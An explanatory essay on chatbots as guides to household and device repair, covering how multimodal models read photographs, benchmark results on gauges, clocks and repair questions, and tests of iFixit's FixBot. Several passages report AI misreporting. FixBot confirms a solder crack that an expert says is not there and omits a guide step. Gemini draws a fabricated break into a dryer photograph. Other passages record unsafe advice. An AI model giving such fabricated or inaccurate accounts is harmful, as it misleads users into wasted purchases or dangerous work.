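# Multimodal chatbots as guides to physical repair, and how much they change

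## How a chatbot turns a photograph into repair advice

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images, sound or video as well as text. Companies began building public chatbots on these models in 2023, and a person with a broken boiler or an unfamiliar fuse box can now photograph it, type a question and get instructions in seconds. An assistant is a chatbot of this kind that a person talks to while doing a task. Many household repairs are expert tasks, meaning they normally need training or experience that most people lack. A novice is someone without that training or experience.

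James Somers described one such exchange in *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking*, a November 2025 article in The New Yorker. A playground sprinkler was not running, so a father photographed a shed full of pipes and gave the picture to ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The chatbot identified the assembly as a backflow preventer and picked out a valve to turn. When he turned it, the water came on.

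A backflow preventer is a one-way device that keeps irrigation water from running back into the drinking supply. Installers usually fit a shut-off valve on each side of it. Any plumber would recognize this arrangement on sight, unlike most parents.

### From pixels to a sentence

OpenAI has not published the internal design of GPT-4o. Open models such as Alibaba's Qwen-VL series mostly share one basic design, and GPT-4o's is probably similar.

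The software first shrinks the photograph and cuts it into a grid of small squares, called patches. Google's vision transformer of 2020, a well-known early design, used images 224 pixels on a side and patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a patch x consists of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The model multiplies these by a table of weights E, learned in training, and adds a code p for the patch's place in the grid. The result is a vector, z = Ex + p, which is a list of numbers that the rest of the model can compute with.

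One patch of the shed photograph might show only a strip of brass. The model relates it to its surroundings through a step called attention, which it repeats over many layers. In each layer, the model adds to every patch's vector a weighted blend of the other patches' vectors, with larger weights for the patches that match it best on a measure learned in training. After enough layers, the vector for the strip of brass also contains information about the lever above it and the pipe on either side.

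A small connecting network then converts the image vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The software also splits any text sent with the photograph into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. The image and text vectors form one sequence, and further layers of attention relate the two, so the word "sprinkler" in a message can change how the model interprets the brass in the photograph.

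The model generates its reply one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the picture and all the text so far. The software picks one of the more probable tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. "Backflow preventer" takes several such picks. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which developers set during training. They feed the model huge numbers of images with the accompanying text and adjust the weights to make that text more probable. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. GPT-4o's training data presumably covered backflow preventers in captions, installation manuals and forum threads with photographs.

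The model takes no measurements and consults no plan of the plumbing during this sequence. It has no information about water pressure, sound or anything behind the wall. Because the software chooses among likely tokens, the same photograph can produce a different answer on a second try. Some assistants search a library of repair guides before they answer, which is called retrieval, and some follow the job by live video. The playground case seems to have involved only one still picture and what the model had learned in training.

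### Five parts of a repair

In any repair somebody has to identify the object, diagnose the fault, choose a procedure, carry it out by hand and check the result.

At the playground, ChatGPT-4o identified the object and chose the procedure, but nobody did much diagnosis. The advice to turn a valve made sense only if somebody had merely shut the water off, and the only test was to turn the valve and look. If the maintenance crew had shut the water off because of a cracked underground pipe, ChatGPT-4o could well have given the same advice from the same photograph.

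The man did everything else. He took a photograph that included the right valve, matched the chatbot's instructions to the part in front of him, decided to follow them, turned the part by hand and saw the result.

Seeing the result took no skill, since water either comes out of a sprinkler or does not. Other repairs are harder to check by eye. A gas joint with a slow leak looks just like a sound one, and a wheel nut half a turn too loose looks just like a tight one. Engineers who build models for robots rank judging the result among the hardest parts of a task. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that Google's model for robots chose the right band 57.4% of the time when sorting video frames into five bands of progress, from just begun to nearly complete. It did much better at finding the moment of a critical event, such as when to stop pouring coffee into a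 cup, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of just under a second. A sprinkler coming on is a similar event, but a novice who asks "is that tight enough?" wants to know how far a job has got, which is harder to judge from pictures.

### What one success can show

The sprinkler case shows that a general-purpose chatbot, with no special preparation for plumbing, can use a photograph of a real, untidy installation to produce an instruction that a novice can follow and that works. No such product was on sale a few years earlier.

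A story about a successful repair is almost no evidence of how often chatbot advice works, because people retell successes more than failures. Suppose the advice works half the time, and people retell one success in five but only one failure in a hundred. Then about 95% of the stories are successes. If the advice worked only one time in five, 83% of the stories would still be successes, so a reader who heard only the stories could hardly tell which success rate was the real one.

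A wrong guess would also have done little harm, because the man could have turned the valve back and would probably have lost only a minute. Advice about a mains cable or a car's brakes has to be right far more often before anyone should follow it, because a mistake could injure or kill them.

He might have managed without the chatbot. He could have found the same device with a web search for "sprinkler pipes shed valve", asked another parent, or tried each valve in turn. If any of these would have worked about as quickly, the chatbot saved him a little trouble but didn't enable him to do anything new.

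### Understanding or recall

Somers reads the episode as a sign that the model understands something about the world. According to *When it Comes to AI*, Cal Newport's commentary on the article, Somers defines thinking as using a "compressed model of the world" to predict what will happen, a definition he partly credits to Eric B. Baum's *What Is Thought?* (2003). After talking to researchers who study language models, he observes that predicting the next token looks much like this. A network cannot store every sentence and picture from its training, so it has to keep regularities instead, and some of these may describe how water, pipes and valves behave. Newport adds that Somers is careful to limit his conclusions.

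A sceptic can explain the same exchange without assuming that the model has any notion of where the water goes. Irrigation systems resemble one another, many owners shut them off for the winter, and a closed valve is a common reason for a dry sprinkler. A model could have given the same answer after learning only which words tend to accompany pictures of brass fittings.

These explanations predict different answers for an unusual installation. If the valve in the customary place fed a drinking fountain, a model with some grasp of flow might trace the pipes, while a model that recalled typical sheds would name the customary valve. Nobody tried that at the playground. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a comparable test in arithmetic, in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems, such as that some of the kiwis a boy picked were smaller than average.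 Every model they tested did substantially worse than on the original wording. That result dates from 2025 and is now weak evidence about models' mathematical ability, since Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad the same year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The term "jagged intelligence" is still useful. It means that skill at one problem is a poor guide to skill at a similar one, whereas in people related skills tend to go together.

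Clocks provide the most telling example of a model recalling an answer instead of reading the image. Advertisers usually photograph watches with the hands at ten past ten. In tests that BAAI's FlagEval Team (2025) published in *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, the model Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered "10:10" for 73% of real clock photographs, whatever the hands showed. The sceptical reading is plainly right for that model on that task, but it would be rash to extend it to every model and every task, given the later scores on clocks.

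### The trouble with dials

Repairs often depend on a reading, such as the pressure in a boiler, the level in an oil gauge, or the voltage on an old needle meter. Multimodal models were very bad at taking these readings in 2025 but have improved quickly since.

MeasureBench, by the FlagEval Team, tests how well models read measuring instruments. It contains 1,272 real photographs of 26 types of instrument and 1,170 computer-made images. Human annotators set a range of acceptable values for each photograph, and an answer counts as correct if it falls within that range. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 18 models tested. On the real photographs, it gave the correct unit 96.2% of the time but the correct value only 30.7% of the time. It scored 80.2% on digital displays, where it only had to read the digits, compared with 31.5% on dials and 3.8% on instruments that combine several kinds of scale.

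Shrinking and patching partly explain this. If the software reduces a photograph 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000, a needle 12 pixels thick becomes 3 pixels thick, and the gaps between tick marks shrink with it. A backflow preventer is still recognisable at that size, but the exact angle of a needle may be lost. Two further results from the FlagEval Team also suggest that the fault lies in the visual part of the system. The versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters use image encoders of the same size, and they read instruments about equally well (14.6% and 14.5%). Letting models write up to 10,240 tokens of reasoning before answering barely changed their accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

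Looking at the picture again helps a model more than extra reasoning in words. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) describes a Google robotics model that can zoom in on a gauge, mark points on it and run a short program to work out proportions between the marks. On Google's own instrument-reading test, the model scored 86%, or 93% with zooming and code, compared with 23% for the previous robotics model and 67% for the general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash. The technique could transfer to a chatbot on a phone, but the scores do not transfer directly, because Google chose the images and built the model for robots that inspect industrial plants.

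The longest public record is of models reading clocks. Alek Safar launched the benchmark ClockBench in September 2025 with 180 analogue faces. A model has to give the time, or recognise that the hands show an impossible one, and then answer follow-up questions such as what the time would be in another city. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that at launch five people read 89.1% of the faces correctly, while the best of eleven models read 13.3%. The median human error was three minutes, and the best model's was an hour. Stanford HAI's 2026 report put the top score at about 50%. By September 2026, according to Illingworth, GPT-5.6 Sol Max had reached 66.7%, against a human baseline of 90.7%.

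GPT-4o, the model in the sprinkler story, scored 5% on ClockBench. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that it had scored 54.8% on an earlier, easier set of dashboard tasks with clocks and gauges. So the chatbot that picked out the right valve in a shed would very likely have misread a clock on the shed wall. Such a gap in ability would be hard to imagine in a plumber, and it means a user cannot safely assume that a chatbot's good advice on one part of a job will be followed by good advice on the next.

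The Decoder notes that Safar keeps the full set of clock faces private so that the answers cannot leak into training data. A model that scores 66.7% on them, against an earlier 13.3%, is therefore no longer answering "ten past ten" from memory. Illingworth's explanation is less flattering. He points out that a clock face has a right answer and that anyone can generate as many labelled examples as they like, and says the gap closed once somebody had made it a benchmark. The FlagEval Team saw a similar effect on a smaller scale when extra training on computer-made gauges raised a model's scores markedly on similar images, but less on real photographs. Developers can train models to read dials this way, but they would find it harder to generate examples of plumbing that has been improvised over forty years.

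Models still had other weaknesses in 2026. *Lost in Motion* (Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 families on videos of a circular gauge, a linear gauge and a Vernier scale in motion, and judged the models too unreliable for safety-critical monitoring. Sometimes a picture doesn't show the reading, because of glare or because the gauge is out of frame, and the model should say so. *InSituMeasure* (2026), a set of 2,922 tasks from real industrial monitoring, includes such cases to test whether a model will decline to give a number. Declining may matter more to a novice than a few points of accuracy, since a novice has little else to check a confident wrong reading against.

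Judging depth is a related difficulty, for example in a shed full of crossing pipes. In *CueClash* (2026), a test of how models judge three-dimensional relations, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 85.7% of 600 questions correctly from images. It scored 95.5% when given the objects' ground coordinates as numbers instead of images. Having it reason in writing about the images added less than a percentage point. So the model could mostly do the geometry, but lost accuracy extracting it from the images.

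### Uplift, tacit knowledge and three questions

Uplift is how much better people do with an assistant than with the best alternative, such as web search. Suppose that 20 novices in 100 can fix a tap unaided, 50 can with a search engine and 60 can with a chatbot. The uplift is 10 percentage points. Comparing the chatbot with no help would give 40 points, which overstates what the chatbot adds. The sprinkler story includes neither comparison, so we can't estimate uplift from it.

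Tacit knowledge is skill that people have but cannot fully put into words. Illingworth quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We can know more than we can tell." The standard workshop example is knowing how much to tighten a part. Trades have found ways to convey some of this knowledge. The instruction on an oil filter to tighten by hand and then a further three quarters of a turn puts a mechanic's feel into words, and a torque wrench replaces the feel with a number. A model trained on text and pictures can pass on what people have recorded in these ways, but it has much less to offer on what nobody has, such as how to feel the slight give of a thread that is about to strip. Turning a valve takes almost no tacit knowledge, so the sprinkler job suited a chatbot but was a weak test of its ability to guide repairs.

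Automation means a machine does a task in place of a person, while augmentation means a person still does the task, but better or faster with the machine's help. The father at the playground is an example of augmentation. The gauge-reading model that Graesser and Xu describe is used for automation. Spot, a walking robot made by Boston Dynamics, goes round a plant and photographs the instruments, and the model reads them, with no inspector on the round. Both uses depend on the same skill at reading pictures, so we cannot tell from a rising benchmark score which of the two will follow.

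Stories like the sprinkler's tend to combine three separate questions. The first is whether guidance from an assistant lets more people do expert tasks (uplift), which experiments with novices can answer task by task. The second is whether AI could do most human work (automation), which depends on machines that can act as well as advise, including in manual jobs. The third is how fast either would spread through homes and firms (diffusion). Price, habit, liability and the age of existing equipment all affect diffusion, and accuracy tests measure none of them. For example, people might not use an assistant that gives excellent advice if an insurer won't cover the work, and a mediocre one could reach hundreds of millions of people within a year or two because it comes free with their phones.

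## FixBot, a repair assistant built on tested guides

ChatGPT apparently answered the father at the playground from its training alone. A company can instead build an assistant just for repair that looks up written instructions before it replies. iFixit, a Californian company that sells parts and tools and publishes free repair guides, released one called FixBot in December 2025 as part of a new phone app. Users describe a fault by typing or speaking and can send photographs.

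Technicians and hobbyists have been writing iFixit's guides for two decades. According to its home page, iFixit has about 125,000 free manuals and 235,000 solutions, covering some 71,000 devices. FixBot also searches the company's question-and-answer forum and a large collection of manufacturers' PDF manuals.

### From a symptom to a guide

According to iFixit's launch statement, FixBot first identifies the exact model from a photograph of the model number or from a list. It then asks questions to narrow down the fault, searches the library, and directs the user to a step-by-step guide. The user can keep asking questions during the repair.

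The device's model comes first because it often determines which part to buy. iFixit gives the example of an iPad with a cracked screen. On the iPad 2, the glass and the display are separate pieces, so an owner whose display still works can replace the glass alone for about $25. On newer iPads the two are fused, so the owner has to replace the whole screen. A chatbot that confuses the models will recommend the wrong part, and its advice will sound as sensible as the correct advice would.

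The questions work by elimination. If a washing machine won't drain but its pump hums, the pump has power, so a blockage is more likely than a broken wire. With eight equally likely causes, three yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right one if each question halves the remaining causes. Good technicians also ask early about whatever is easy to check.

FixBot may not always ask questions before it gives a diagnosis. In a demonstration on iFixit's *Meet FixBot, Your AI Repair Helper*, a user reports that an iPhone 15 is slow and sometimes shuts off. FixBot searches for "iPhone 15 unexpected shutdown", gets nine results and replies that the phone needs a new battery. A worn battery is a common cause of those symptoms, but the phone's settings show how much capacity the battery has left. Asking for that figure would have tested the diagnosis before the owner bought anything.

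### How retrieval works

FixBot's library search is an example of retrieval. iFixit spent over a year on its own search engine and has not explained how it ranks results, but most such systems work similarly. Software splits the library into short passages and computes a vector for each passage and for the user's question, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It scores each passage by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, (q · d) / (|q| |d|), where q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they have little in common. Many systems combine this with keyword search, which is better at finding exact part numbers.

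The software copies the best-scoring passages into the model's input with the question, so the reply depends on the retrieved text as well as on the model's training.

A sample exchange on the iFixit website shows why this should reduce invented answers. A user asks where the short screw goes on the lower bracket of an iPhone 11. FixBot answers that the bracket has four screws of 1.6 mm and one of 1.3 mm, and links to step 26 of the battery guide, where the photograph marks each screw in colour. A model working from memory might confuse that figure with thousands of similar ones for other phones, and assign 1.2 or 1.4 mm about the same probability as 1.3. With the guide in its input, the model only has to copy the number, and the user can check it in the guide.

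At launch, Engadget's *iFixit's new app uses AI to help you repair your stuff* and Gizmodo's *iFixit Made an AI Assistant to Help You Fix Your Gadgets* misleadingly described FixBot as trained on the guides, and iFixit's own announcement of the app (2025) used the same word. The company gave a more exact account in *Feedback: ifixit missed the mark with FixBot*, a forum thread in which a user demanded the product's removal. iFixit replied that FixBot uses existing language models and gives them software tools for searching iFixit, since training a new model would cost tens of millions of dollars. When a volunteer corrects a guide, FixBot can therefore use the correction without retraining.

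Even with retrieval, FixBot can go wrong in several ways. It may misidentify the device's model and accurately quote the wrong guide. If the library has nothing on the device, FixBot turns to manufacturers' documents, web searches and guides to similar models. According to Engadget, it warns the user when information comes from outside iFixit's library. FixBot may also retrieve the right guide but leave out a step. If identification, search and wording each went right 95% of the time, independently of one another, all three would go right only about 86% of the time.

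### What iFixit has disclosed about accuracy

iFixit says that it tests FixBot on "thousands of real repair questions" to catch bad answers, and that FixBot is much better than other systems at not making things up. It also concedes that FixBot makes mistakes, and that advice on an undocumented machine, such as a 2003 Kenmore dryer, won't be as good as a guide that people have tried.

iFixit does not appear to have published a score from those tests, and neither the launch statement nor the product pages include one. On the website Product Hunt, in *FixBot by iFixit*, a user asked how accurate the image analysis was on old or damaged devices. iFixit replied that FixBot supports over 75,000 devices, many of them very old, which describes its coverage but not its accuracy.

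Chief executive Kyle Wiens told The Verge that FixBot had assisted with 15,000 successful repairs during its trial period. The success rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts. It would be 75% if there were 20,000 attempts but 10% if there were 150,000. Some of those users would have managed with the written guide alone.

FixBot's uplift should be measured against the guide, because the guide is free and easy to find. The critic in the *Feedback* thread argued that searching the web for a device's name and "repair guide iFixit" gives a result as good as FixBot's best, with no risk of hallucination. That objection is fair when the repair has a guide and the cause is known. FixBot can add more when the owner doesn't know what is wrong, or when the guide doesn't match the machine.

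### Three repairs at The Verge

The most detailed independent test is Sean Hollister's *I couldn’t fix it with iFixit’s AI FixBot*, which The Verge published the week FixBot launched. Hollister, a senior editor there, tried FixBot on a games console, an old television monitor and a heat pump.

The job was to fit a new cartridge slot to a Japanese Nintendo 64 so that it would play American games. iFixit already had a guide for this. In text, FixBot more or less repeated the guide, and in voice mode it added encouragement as the screws came out. Then the console's two front feet fell to the ground. The written guide includes a step for removing them before turning the console over, but FixBot had left it out.

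Hollister also asked how far to tighten the screws. FixBot told him to stop when they were snug and he felt resistance, to avoid stripping the plastic threads. He thought this was good advice, and it probably is, but a novice still has to learn what snug feels like.

The lid then wouldn't close. FixBot suggested that the new slot was not fully seated, or that the loose feet had got caught inside. Hollister then reached the daily limit of 15 free minutes of voice and had to continue in text. FixBot next suggested that the problem was the buttons and their springs. Hollister found the real cause himself before FixBot gave it. The plastic power button has to line up with the switch on the circuit board as the lid goes down. Google's Gemini, a general chatbot, had given him this explanation the first time he asked.

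The monitor was a Sony PVM, a professional model with a cathode-ray tube that collectors prize for old games. It turned on only when he nudged the power cord. FixBot began well, with warnings and a request for the model number, but then told him to discharge the anode before opening the case. The anode is the tube's high-voltage connection. It is inside the case, and a mistake in handling it could be fatal. FixBot also advised pushing a tool under the anode's rubber cap. Andy King, who founded the website CRT Database, told Hollister that the caps on this type of monitor are glued on and break easily, and that it is better to leave the set unplugged for a long time so the charge drains away.

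iFixit then added Sony's service manual to the library. In a second conversation FixBot did recommend letting the charge drain, so the extra document helped with safety. It did not help with the diagnosis. FixBot told Hollister to take out the main board and remelt the solder around the power circuitry, which is not on that board. It had never asked about the cord, and when he raised the subject himself it maintained that cracked solder joints were often the root cause. Shown a photograph of the joints, it reported signs of a crack. King looked at them and said they were fine. The cord was broken.

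Even if solder joints were the more likely fault, checking them first would have been a mistake. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the solder is at fault and a 30% chance that the cord is, and that checking the solder takes two hours and checking the cord takes a minute. Checking the cord first takes 1 + 0.7 × 120 = 85 minutes on average, while checking the solder first takes 120 + 0.4 × 1 = 120.4 minutes. Hollister's cord was much more than 30% likely to be at fault, because moving it made the set come on.

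The Mitsubishi heat pump was blowing too little warm air. FixBot, like other chatbots, gave a long list of ideas that included cleaning the filters. Cleaning them seemed to solve the problem. Before reporting this, Hollister followed FixBot's other advice and gave it the exact model and the colour of the status light. FixBot worked through a series of possible faults and then told him to call a technician, without ever asking whether he had cleaned the filters.

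Wiens blamed the manuals, which the model followed in each case. A factory service manual for a television is written for technicians, who would have ruled out a bad cord before opening the set, and the heat pump's manual probably told owners to call a professional. If Wiens is right, FixBot's search for the monitor succeeded, but its advice was still bad because the manual assumed the reader had already done the easy checks. iFixit's own troubleshooting pages start with the power cable, he said, but iFixit doesn't write service manuals for 30-year-old televisions.

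Three repairs by one journalist in launch week can't establish an error rate, and two of them fell outside the consumer electronics that iFixit documents best. The mistake on the console is harder to excuse, since FixBot had a tested guide for that repair and still left out a step. Wiens accepted some of the criticism. iFixit labeled voice mode "alpha" the same week, and he said the company had a responsibility to do better on dangerous equipment such as cathode-ray tubes and microwaves.

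### The forum that FixBot draws on

A commenter on the launch statement warned that if newcomers ask FixBot instead of the forum, volunteers will write fewer answers, and iFixit will end up with "a dumb chat bot and a dead forum". The risk is greatest for new products. A 2015 answer about a 2012 laptop is still good, but somebody has to discover the common faults of next year's phone and write them down before FixBot can retrieve them.

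Wiens called the concern reasonable. He replied on the iFixit page that volunteers get tired of the same questions, and that only 30 to 60% of questions receive an answer. FixBot could answer the repetitive questions, leaving volunteers free to work on the interesting ones. It also asks users what they have already tried and can help them write a better forum post.

Whether this works depends on which questions leave the forum. The library loses nothing if yet another question about a cracked screen goes elsewhere. In iFixit's *Feedback: Using FixBot in Answers*, Wiens went further and proposed letting FixBot post answers to old questions that nobody had answered. Most of the regulars who replied were in favour, provided its answers were clearly labelled. Several also wanted a waiting period, with suggestions from a few weeks to several years. A German-speaking moderator already found FixBot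 useful for questions that had stumped the whole team.

One regular, though also in favour, pointed out that new volunteers start with easy questions. If FixBot answers those, the forum may recruit fewer of the people who later solve the hard ones. The regular also asked whether iFixit would track the share of questions that humans answer before and after FixBot's introduction. That share would be the best evidence for settling the argument. Wiens agreed to the labels and said he would look into letting users summon FixBot by name, but he did not address the question about tracking. People were still commenting on the thread in late May 2026, and one asked whether FixBot had started answering.

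### FixBot Pro and the tools of 2026

iFixit has since added an edition for repair shops, refurbishers and field-service teams. iFixit's *FixBot Pro* (2026) lists shared workspaces, higher limits and the option to upload a firm's own manuals. Uploads fill gaps in the library, and professionals are the readers for whom service manuals are written, so the mismatch that Wiens described should matter less to them. The page has no accuracy figures either.

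As of July 2026, free users could send 14 messages a day, with a maximum of seven in half an hour. These limits are tight for an assistant that works by asking questions, because each answer the user gives uses up a message. Paying users had 500 messages and 150 minutes of voice a day. The free plan no longer included voice, which iFixit's *How to Use FixBot* still labels as experimental. There seems to have been no later independent test as detailed as Hollister's, so it is unclear how much the advice has improved.

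Wrench Board, a rival tool for circuit boards, goes further than FixBot in preventing invented answers. Fight to Repair Newsletter (2026) interviewed its creator, Alexis Chapellier, in *How AI Is Set To Transform Electronics Repair*. The tool runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The user supplies a board's schematic and layout file, and the assistant highlights connections and simulates faults while the user does the soldering. Chapellier designed it so that it cannot name a component that doesn't exist. This is practical because software can check every part label against the schematic, but it has no similar reference for checking a claim that a solder joint looks cracked.

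Chapellier says that anyone can use Wrench Board to learn about a board, but that real diagnosis requires a microscope, a soldering iron, a multimeter and basic knowledge of electronics. Wiens told the newsletter that the main limit would be getting schematics, which are still very rare. Ten American states now have right-to-repair laws that require manufacturers to share such documents with owners.

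## How good repair advice is: 991 questions put to six models

iFixit has not published how often FixBot's advice is right, but researchers at the University of Illinois and the University of Toronto have tested the advice of general-purpose models. Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions*, put 991 repair questions to six language models and used a seventh to grade the answers.

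### How the test worked

The questions came from Reddit, where people describe broken devices and other users suggest repairs. The researchers searched for phrases such as "stopped working" and "will not turn on", favoured posts with a lot of discussion, and cut out personal stories. The final set has 350 questions about recovering lost data, 335 about phones and 306 about computers.

In each field, a technician with over ten years' experience wrote the reference answers. The technicians could see the five most popular Reddit comments on each question and borrow from, correct or ignore them. Three other experts then checked the answers and revised 31 of them.

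The six models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek 3.2. Each answered every question once in English and once in Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model from the same family as GPT-5.4, judged the answers. It gave each one marks from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness and practicality, and a 1 or a 0 for safety. A 0 meant that a non-expert who followed the advice might get hurt, damage the device or lose data. The judge had the technician's answer only when it marked correctness.

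The overall score is the average of the four marks on a common scale:

score = (correctness/5 + completeness/5 + practicality/5 + safety) / 4

Since three of the marks start at 1, even the worst possible answer scores 0.15.

### High scores for answers with gaps

GPT-5.4 came first in all three fields. Its best result was 0.84, for data recovery in English. On those 350 questions it averaged 4.8 out of 5 for completeness and 3.8 for practicality, and the judge called 96% of its answers safe. Its average for correctness was only 3.4. On the judge's scale, a 3 is partly accurate but misses important technical points, and a 4 is accurate with small omissions.

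An answer can be rated nearly complete and still miss important points, because the judge marked completeness without seeing the technician's answer. It could only assess whether the advice looked thorough. A novice reading the same advice is in much the same position.

The averages below are for questions in English. They come from Rahman and colleagues' category scores, weighted by the number of questions in each category.

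| Model | Safe answers, data recovery | Safe answers, computers | Safe answers, phones | Correctness, phones (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 88% | 75% | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 85% | 79% | 57% | 3.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76% | 76% | 47% | 2.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 67% | 40% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Claude 4.6 | 51% | 47% | 18% | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 66% | 36% | 13% | 2.6 |

Every model's advice was least safe on phones. Opening a phone usually means heating it to soften the glue and working next to a lithium-ion battery, which can catch fire if a tool punctures it. Three models gave safe advice on less than a quarter of phone questions. Even GPT-5.4 gave safe advice on only 75% of them, and that share fell to 47% in Bangla.

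Advice marked unsafe would not always have hurt someone. When Rahman and colleagues looked at Claude's low marks, they mostly found missing or inadequate warnings about things such as batteries and liquid damage. The instructions asked the models for "one concise paragraph", which probably made this worse by leaving little room for warnings. But all six models had the same instructions, and some still included the warnings.

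Safe advice isn't always useful. Telling someone to take a phone to a shop, for example, is safe but doesn't help them repair it. Llama was the least accurate of the six models on phones but the third safest, because its advice was cautious and thin.

### What the models got wrong

The most serious mistakes in data recovery were about the order of the steps. A failing hard drive may stop working after a few more hours of reading, so technicians first copy the whole drive to a healthy one, then try to recover the files from the copy. GPT-5.4 sometimes recommended running a disk repair program before copying anything. This can destroy the files the owner is trying to save, because the program writes changes to the original drive. GPT-5.4 also tended to suggest software when the fault was physical.

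On phones, it sometimes described hazardous battery work, or repairs that need a technician, without saying where an amateur should stop. It was weak on circuit board damage. It often left out the continuity test, which checks whether current still passes between two points, and the repairs needed if it doesn't, such as rebuilding a torn solder pad or bridging the gap with a wire. On computers, it gave long lists of commands without picking out the most likely next step, and it did not always say when a machine was not worth repairing.

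Some failures may come from missing documentation more than from poor reasoning. When asked how to diagnose Face ID, Apple's face recognition, on an iPhone 12 mini after a battery replacement, the models gave generic answers. Rahman and colleagues point out that the procedure depends on Apple's own diagnostic software and calibration tools, and that Apple shares little about either.

GPT-5.4 did best on locked or encrypted drives, loose connectors and cables, and faults a person can find by looking or taking a simple electrical measurement.

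### How far to trust the scores

The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, may have been biased towards GPT-5.4, a related model. On phone questions, GPT-5.4 led DeepSeek by 0.3 of a mark in correctness, which the judge graded against a technician's answer, and by 18 percentage points in safety, which it graded without one. Bias might explain some of the safety lead, but not the gap between DeepSeek and Claude, since neither is related to the judge. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that an AI judge can be biased or miss technical details, and that grading by human experts would have been a useful check.

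They also calculated the rank correlation between marks across all 11,892 answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that two marks put the answers in the same order. The correlation between correctness and safety was only 0.10, so a technically accurate answer was hardly more likely than an inaccurate one to be marked safe. Practicality and safety had a correlation of 0.63. Clear, realistic advice may tend to be safe, or the judge, with no reference answer for either mark, may have rewarded the same careful tone in both.

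The test left out photographs, and Rahman and colleagues dropped posts that depended on pictures and lacked enough detail in the text. The models' scores therefore don't measure the ability to pick out the right valve in a photograph, which is what made the playground sprinkler story remarkable.

The models also could not ask follow-up questions. They had to "work with the information given" and reply once, although many of the questions were incomplete. A real conversation can go better. In *Claude diagnosed my washing machine problem in minutes*, Sood (2026) describes a machine that showed a cryptic error code and seemed ready to scrap. Claude asked questions until Sood found the real fault, which cost nothing to fix. One published success is weak evidence, but the benchmark could not measure this kind of exchange.

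Rahman and colleagues did not measure uplift either. Nobody carried out the repairs, and the researchers did not score the advice that people would otherwise have used. The popular Reddit comments would have made a good comparison, because the researchers had already collected them and noticed that some were misleading or unsafe. Without such a comparison, we can't tell whether an average correctness score of 3.3 is better or worse than that of the advice the owner of a broken phone would have found anyway. The models may also have seen some of these public threads in training, which would inflate their scores.

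The results also describe models that are no longer the latest. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2 and Google has released Gemini 4. There seem to be no published scores for them on the 991 questions. The newer models may well do much better, as they have on reading clocks, though developers would find it harder to generate training examples of failing hard drives than of clock faces.

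### A Honda that would not start

The benchmark has no questions about cars, but *Can AI Accurately Diagnose Car Problems?* (Schmid, 2026) describes how a mechanic on the YouTube channel Royalty Auto Service tested ChatGPT on one. A 2016 Honda Civic would not start, and something under the bonnet buzzed when the driver turned the ignition. ChatGPT suggested checking a starter relay that is hard to reach. The mechanic first did an easier test, checking whether current could pass through the ignition switch.

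ChatGPT eventually concluded that the car needed a new ignition switch, but it had left out a voltage test on the switch's input wire. The switch passes on the current that reaches it through that wire. If nothing comes out, either the switch has failed or no current is arriving, perhaps because of a blown fuse. The test shows which of these is the problem, and without it the owner could pay for a new switch and still have a car that won't start.

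FixBot made a similar mistake when it told Hollister to remelt solder before it asked about the power cord. In both cases the user knew enough to try something easier first, but a novice would probably have gone looking for the relay.

The Autopian's *Here's Why You Shouldn't Blindly Trust AI For Car Repair* describes a couple who tried to fix their car without a mechanic. They had replaced a sun visor in their 2020 Chevrolet Tahoe, and the next day the car wouldn't start, although the dashboard lit up. They asked an AI system, and the husband then disconnected the battery to reset the car's computers, which left the car completely dead. The article suggests first measuring the battery's voltage with an $8 multimeter, because a visor light left on overnight can drain even a new battery.

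The author then asked ChatGPT the question, and it started with the fuses and rated a drained battery as unlikely. A reader who asked the same question got a reply that listed the battery first and gave the voltages to look for. A novice sees only one of these replies and can't easily tell which kind it is. Rahman and colleagues set the models to always pick their most probable wording, so their scores don't measure this variation.

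### Documented harm

There seems to be no well-documented case of an injury caused by a chatbot's repair advice. The recorded cases involve wasted time, bad diagnoses and instructions the chatbot should never have given. The Tahoe's owners lost time and the use of their car, and had not posted an update when The Autopian published its article.

The owner of a tumble dryer gave Google's Gemini a photograph of the dryer's heating element, according to Lenta.ru's *Раскрыта опасность нейросетей для ремонта бытовой техники* (2026), which relays a TechRadar story about a Reddit post. Gemini's diagnosis was a break in the coil. The owner couldn't see one and asked for an arrow pointing to it. Gemini returned the photograph with an arrow added and a break drawn into the coil. Commenters on the post suggested that Gemini had added the arrow with an image generator, which had also redrawn the heating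 element.

Asking to see the fault was a sensible check that would have worked with a human technician. Here it produced false evidence for the original mistake and probably led to the purchase of a heating element that wasn't needed. The commenters recommended testing the element with a meter instead, which does not depend on the chatbot.

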